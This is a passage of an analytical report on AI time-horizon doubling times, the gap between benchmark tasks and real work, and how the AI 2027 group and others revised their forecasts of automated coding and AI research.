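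Impossible tasks could therefore account for all of Naam's 33-fold gap, but they can't explain the gap at a 50% success rate. Even if 19.4% of tasks were impossible, the 50% horizon would be only about 40% shorter. The gap at 50% is 18-fold if the work-week horizon that METR reportedly measured for GPT-6 Astra means 40 hours, since OpenAI's October data imply 2.2 hours. A constant share of impossible tasks would also leave the growth rate unchanged, so this objection weakens Naam's estimate of the gap more than his claim that it is widening.

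The Epoch Capabilities Index may also not be the ideal measure, which matters for the 26.7-hour figure but not much for the comparison between the same models. If Naam used the same 12 minutes for both ratios, a 33-fold gap gives a calculated horizon of 6.6 hours. METR's 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, so a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of 7 to 10 hours. Using METR's own measurement instead of the index would therefore make the gap slightly larger.

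The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam replies that Anthropic has not published data as detailed as OpenAI's, and criticises the company for redacting the strongest evidence from METR's assessment of its progress. That assessment covers only well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic's agents are ahead on messier work. But a lead can't plausibly explain a 33-fold gap, because it would have to be five doublings long, or nearly two years at METR's recent rate.

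Anthropic has published a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Applying the logistic curve to these shares would imply a horizon that doubled at least every five weeks, much faster than any benchmark trend. Most of the rise in the share probably reflects staff giving Claude more of the work, and some of the data are Claude's own ratings.

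The gap may arise partly because the two scales measure human time differently. METR bases its task lengths on people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers in the comparison by Kwa and colleagues. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a 12-minute task on OpenAI's scale would take 1 to 3.6 hours on METR's. That would shrink a 33-fold gap to between 2- and 7-fold without any change in the agents or their rate of improvement.

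### What a gap costs, and what a slower rate costs

A 33-fold gap adds five doublings to the number needed to reach any target. Those five doublings take 22 months at METR's 130.8-day doubling time and 33 months at 196.5 days. A longer doubling time multiplies the whole wait, so it adds little time for a near target and a lot for a distant one.

The table applies both of them to a forecast that starts from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon, and it assumes the 33-fold gap holds at 50% success. The slower rate is a doubling time of 196.5 days, 50% longer than METR's recent estimate.

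| Assumption about real work | Work-month (167 hours) | Work-year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| No gap, 130.8 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 33-fold gap, 130.8 days | April 2029 | July 2030 |
| No gap, 196.5 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |
| 33-fold gap, 196.5 days | November 2030 | October 2032 |

For both targets, the 33-fold gap adds more delay than the slower rate. A 50% longer doubling time would add more delay than the gap only for targets more than ten doublings away, which from this starting point means time horizons above about 12,000 hours. The combined delay is longer than the sum of the two, because the five extra doublings also take longer at the slower rate.

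Extrapolating directly from OpenAI's data gives dates similar to those in the second row. A horizon of 2.2 hours in October 2026, doubling every five months, reaches a work-month in May 2029 and a work-year in November 2030. These dates depend on only two measurements and on tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

Forecasters also have to avoid counting the gap twice. Anyone who chose a work-year target because benchmark tasks are cleaner than real ones has already allowed for some of the difference, so adding another five doublings would make the forecast date too late.

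There is some evidence that the gap stays roughly constant. Kwa and colleagues saw similar progress on messy and clean tasks. Based on OpenAI's two bands, the 50% gap was about 14-fold in March, measured against Opus 4.6, and 18-fold in October, measured against GPT-6 Astra. The difference is a third of a doubling, well within the error of either estimate.

Most other evidence covers only one point in time. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes SWE-CoWork, a benchmark that puts agents in a simulated software company. Each of its 101 assignments comes with 26 simulated colleagues, who hold scattered and sometimes conflicting requirements. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 63% of the tests that check whether the code works, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. This confirms a large gap, but only repeating the benchmark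 with later models would show whether it is closing.

### Work that researchers keep for themselves

OpenAI's success rates all exclude work that researchers did not delegate to an agent. In September, high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If AI improves more slowly at those tasks, the doubling time for delegated work will make full automation look closer than it is.

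Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of end-to-end AI research, although some parts of it are becoming automated with humans still involved. Models also remain weak at judgment. In METR's November tests, by Kinniment and colleagues, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

There is no doubling time for this kind of work, but OpenAI's staff have noticed a change. In the interviews for the November report, they complained about the agents' research judgment and said that the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed came from humans. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said Codex had helped generate key insights about pre-training.

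## How have published automation forecasts moved with the doubling time?

The group behind the *AI 2027* scenario has revised its forecast of automated coding every few months and published many of the inputs. The table shows the group's doubling times and the median dates of two of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo (a former OpenAI researcher) and Eli Lifland.

| Forecast | Doubling time | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
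|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 4.5 months | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | 5.5 months | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | 4 months (Kokotajlo), 4.5 months (Lifland) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | one of three methods | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April 2025 dates are for a "superhuman coder", which must be much faster and cheaper than human engineers, while the later dates are for the Automated Coder.

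Lifland's estimated doubling time was 4.5 months and his median forecast was 2030 in both April 2025 and April 2026. Changes in the doubling time explain little of the delay in his forecast during 2025 but most of the advance in April 2026.

### The forecast behind AI 2027

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes. They chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. This was a compromise between METR's seven-month doubling time since 2019, which they trusted more, and the faster recent trends of 3.5 months from 2024 onward and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified.

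They disagreed far more about the time horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland thought such a coder should handle six-month real-world projects, and raised this to 10 work-years on METR's scale because METR's tasks are cleaner and its human testers know less about the project. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 work-months. He pointed out that METR's human testers score a time horizon of only about 90 minutes, so AI might outperform people at many tasks long before its horizon reaches years.

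Jurkovic's target was 9.9 doublings away and Lifland's was 16.3. At a constant seven months per doubling, the horizon reaches Jurkovic's target in December 2030 and Lifland's in September 2034. At a constant 4.5 months, it reaches Jurkovic's in November 2028, about two years earlier, and Lifland's in April 2031, nearly three and a half years earlier.

Yet both forecasters got a median of 2027 from this model, because it included two other factors that made the forecast earlier. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. On its own, this moved Lifland's date from April 2031 to April 2028. In the model, AI also speeds up AI research well before it can do all the coding. With Lifland's median inputs and no shortening of the doublings, this speedup moved the date to September 2028. Each factor made his date roughly two and a half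 to three years earlier, nearly as large a change as using a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of seven.

Both forecasters weighed the model's date alongside a second model and factors that neither model included. Lifland settled on 2030 and Jurkovic on 2028.

### titotal's critique

In June 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a critique of the forecast, objecting in part to its curve with shortening doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total. The horizon then becomes infinite in December 2028, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. In the simulations that used this curve, even an enormous increase in the target horizon could therefore delay the forecast date only slightly.

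titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it fitted the past badly. Several other curves fitted METR's data well and gave dates years apart.

*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* attributes the poor backward fit largely to a bug in how the model calculated AI's effect on the speed of research. Fixing the bug moved the median nine months later. Corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, had already added 18 months, 13 of them from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. Together, the corrections moved Lifland's median in this model from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut his probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. None of the listed corrections changed the doubling time.

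The forecasters rejected the objection to superexponential growth and wrote that they should have given such growth a probability above 45%. They argued that the horizon must eventually become infinite, and that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another. The second argument is a reason to expect doublings to get easier as tasks get longer, but it doesn't support any particular rate. The 10% rate was a guess that moved Lifland's date by three years, so titotal was right that it needed stronger evidence.

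Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, later found that 80% horizons had grown 1.04 times as fast as in a central run of the April 2025 model that kept pace with the scenario, and only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve the group first published, which contained an error. But ten months is too short to tell titotal's preferred curve from the forecasters', because over that time a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last gains only about a sixth of a doubling on one with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months.

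### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the earlier model in December. It still used METR's trend to estimate how much effective compute full coding automation needs, but it also modelled the growth of compute, the number of researchers and AI's contribution to research. With Lifland's median inputs, it forecast the superhuman coder for December 2031, whereas the old model, with shortening doublings, had forecast it for January 2027.

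Of the five-year difference, the group attributed about two years to AI speeding up research less before full automation. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, and so did accounting for the compute that researchers need for experiments. Updated inputs, mostly for the time horizon trend, added the remaining year, including 0.6 years because 80% horizons had grown more slowly than the group expected. At most a fifth of the delay therefore came from the horizon trend, although the doubling time had lengthened from 4.5 to 5.5 months.

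Kokotajlo tested the doubling time by itself. When he stopped later doublings from getting easier and kept his other inputs, his Automated Coder date moved five years later, to 2034. When he then switched to a doubling time of about four months, the date moved back to 2030. If he had been using 5.5 months before, as the group's next update indicates, cutting the doubling time by 27% roughly halved the wait. If every doubling took the same time, the wait would have shrunk by only 27%. The likely reason for the larger drop is that compute and staff grow more slowly in the model's later years, so a slower trend leaves more doublings for the years when each takes longest.

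He didn't adopt the four-month figure, because he expected growth to fall back towards the long-run average once companies could no longer scale up reinforcement learning so quickly. Lifland's final date depended even more on judgment. His run of the model gave late 2030, and he moved this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data.

### What the April 2026 revision changed

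By April 2026, Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) cited METR's faster trend on TH1.1, new models that had kept up the pace since 2024, and their own further analysis as reasons for the change. Both forecasters' median dates for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier.

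At the same time, Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, lowered the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. The group didn't publish the effect of each change, but the date formula gives a rough estimate of each. The table starts from an 80% horizon of 2.4 hours for Opus 4.6, a fifth of its 50% horizon.

| Kokotajlo's inputs | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
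|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months, three-year target (old) | April 2031 | April 2029 |
| 4 months, three-year target | November 2029 | May 2028 |
| 5.5 months, one-year target | July 2030 | January 2029 |
| 4 months, one-year target (new) | April 2029 | March 2028 |

With a constant doubling time, the two changes together bring the date forward by 23 months. The shorter doubling time accounts for 15 to 17 of those months, depending on which change comes first, and the lower target accounts for the rest. If each doubling instead takes less time than the one before, the two changes bring the date forward by about 13 months, of which the shorter doubling time accounts for about 10. So the shorter doubling time probably produced between two thirds and four fifths of the combined effect. The target matters less because dividing it by three removes only 1.6 doublings, while a shorter doubling time speeds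 up every doubling.

Lifland's forecast is a useful check because the update mentions no change in his target. In January 2026 his forecast date was about six years away, and shortening that wait in proportion to his doubling time moves the date 13 months earlier. His forecast actually moved 18 months. Other changes, such as the higher horizons of the newly measured models, could explain the remaining five months or so, or the date may respond more than proportionally to the doubling time, as it did in Kokotajlo's December test.

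### Coding speed-up and revenue

Kokotajlo had been uneasy about the time horizon for some time. In December he wondered whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough to automate coding or whether a horizon of 100 years would be needed. These horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years even if each doubling took only four months.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, gave two reasons for adding other methods in August. The first is that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. The second is that forecasters disagree about how much easier the doublings get, which can move the forecast date enormously.

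Their preferred alternative was coding speed-up, the factor by which AI assistance makes an AI company's software engineers faster. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolated the excess over 1:

date = today + *d* × log₂( (*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1) )

Here *u* is today's speed-up, *U* is the speed-up at which a company has an Automated Coder, and *d* is the doubling time of the excess (the speed-up minus 1). Kokotajlo's medians were *u* = 2, *U* = 20 and *d* = five months. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

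With only four doublings left, a one-month error in the doubling time moves this method's forecast date by about four months, compared with nearly ten months for the one-year horizon target. The choice of target also has little effect on this method's date, since using the full AI Futures Model's value of 32 instead of 20 adds less than four months.

But engineers' current speed-up is much harder to measure than a time horizon. A METR experiment found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because METR thought that people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In April, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, the date would be September 2027 for a current speed-up of 4, May 2029 for 1.2 and April 2030 for 1.04.

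The evidence for the doubling time is also thin. In Anthropic's surveys, the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so its excess over 1 doubled about every two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model in the later survey, Claude Mythos Preview, was above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then used five months, partly out of respect for researchers who thought the growth was slower. The surveys are hard to compare because the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the company's heaviest users of its coding tool, while the later one is a geometric mean.

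The AI Futures Project related the leading AI developer's annualized revenue to Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and guessed the revenue at which a company would have an Automated Coder. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The project expected growth to slow and assumed revenue was currently rising five- to sevenfold a year, doubling every four to five months.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. He also noted that events had been moving at about 75% of the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario, which implied a date of mid-2027, or early 2028 if the pace was nearer 60%.

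The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for every method. The group admits that it may have unconsciously favoured its existing views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple speed-up model before he set his own inputs for it. The match also depends on the disputed assumption that each doubling is easier than the last. With Kokotajlo's April inputs, the speed-up method puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. A constant four-month doubling time gives April 2029, 11 months later. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, the date is March 2028, two months earlier than the speed-up method's.

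The three forecasters still differed from one another more than the methods did. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, and Lifland's 80% interval ran from June 2027 to October 2070. From August on, all their dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

### The move to 2027

The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026, ten days before METR published its new time horizons. Lifland and colleagues now all thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

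The main cause was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The forecasters then estimated the new date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing and interpreting experiments | July or September 2027 |
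| Exponential extrapolation of staff's own estimates of how much AI adds to their work | mid-2028 |
| Extrapolation of the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the research speed-up gained per point on the Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

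The first four methods do not extrapolate a time horizon, so a new doubling time would not change their dates. But they rely heavily on evidence about one company, much of it from that company's staff.

The February 2027 date is the least secure because it comes from a small and unusual part of the model's runs. It moved later when the forecasters also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's total speed-up were 1.3 instead of 2. Dividing the 1.3 between AI and other causes in the same proportions gives an AI contribution of about 1.2, no more than the forecasters assumed for May. If an observation had less than a 4% chance under a model, either the model or the observation may be wrong, and the November forecast mostly revises the model.

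### Kwa's model without time horizons

Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model, from his February 2026 METR note, is a simpler check on these forecasts. Instead of a time horizon, it predicts the share *f* of AI research tasks that AI can do:

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*E* / *E*₀)^*v*

*E* is the effective compute of the best AI, *E*₀ is the level at which it can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly automation rises with effective compute. People do the remaining tasks, which limit the pace of research. If AI can do half the tasks, the same staff can put twice as much work into each task that is left. In this model AI never reaches 100%, so Kwa's median date of 2032 is for 99% automation.

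The model still contains something like a doubling time. Kwa assumed that, to begin with, algorithms become five times as efficient each year and compute grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. For the values of *v* he considered plausible, the odds of automation, *f*/(1 − *f*), then double every 5 to 14 months, or about every nine months in the middle of the range. He put *f* between 25% and 50% in January 2026. Going from 37.5% to 99% takes 7.4 doublings of the odds, which end in September 2031 at nine months each, in late 2028 at the fastest rate and in May 2034 at the slowest. (This leaves out AI's effect on research speed and the later slowdown in compute, which push in opposite directions.)

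Kwa found that the date depends most on *v* and on how quickly new algorithms become harder to find. It falls after 2036 only if he uses pessimistic values for both. He gave the exact year little weight, because he built the model in about 15 hours and its inputs are educated guesses. One way to estimate *v*, he suggested, is to use time horizons and correct for the difference between benchmarks and real work, which could make the horizon trend an input to the model again.

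The evidence from Anthropic would also bring Kwa's date forward. If AI has raised the effective amount of research labour there tenfold, as Cotra tentatively estimated, Kwa's model implies that AI could already do 90% of the tasks in October 2026. From 37.5% in January, the odds would have doubled about every 2.3 months, more than twice as fast as the fastest rate above. If they went back to doubling every nine months, AI would reach 99% in about June 2029, three years before Kwa's median. At the fastest rate in his range, it would reach 99% in March 2028.
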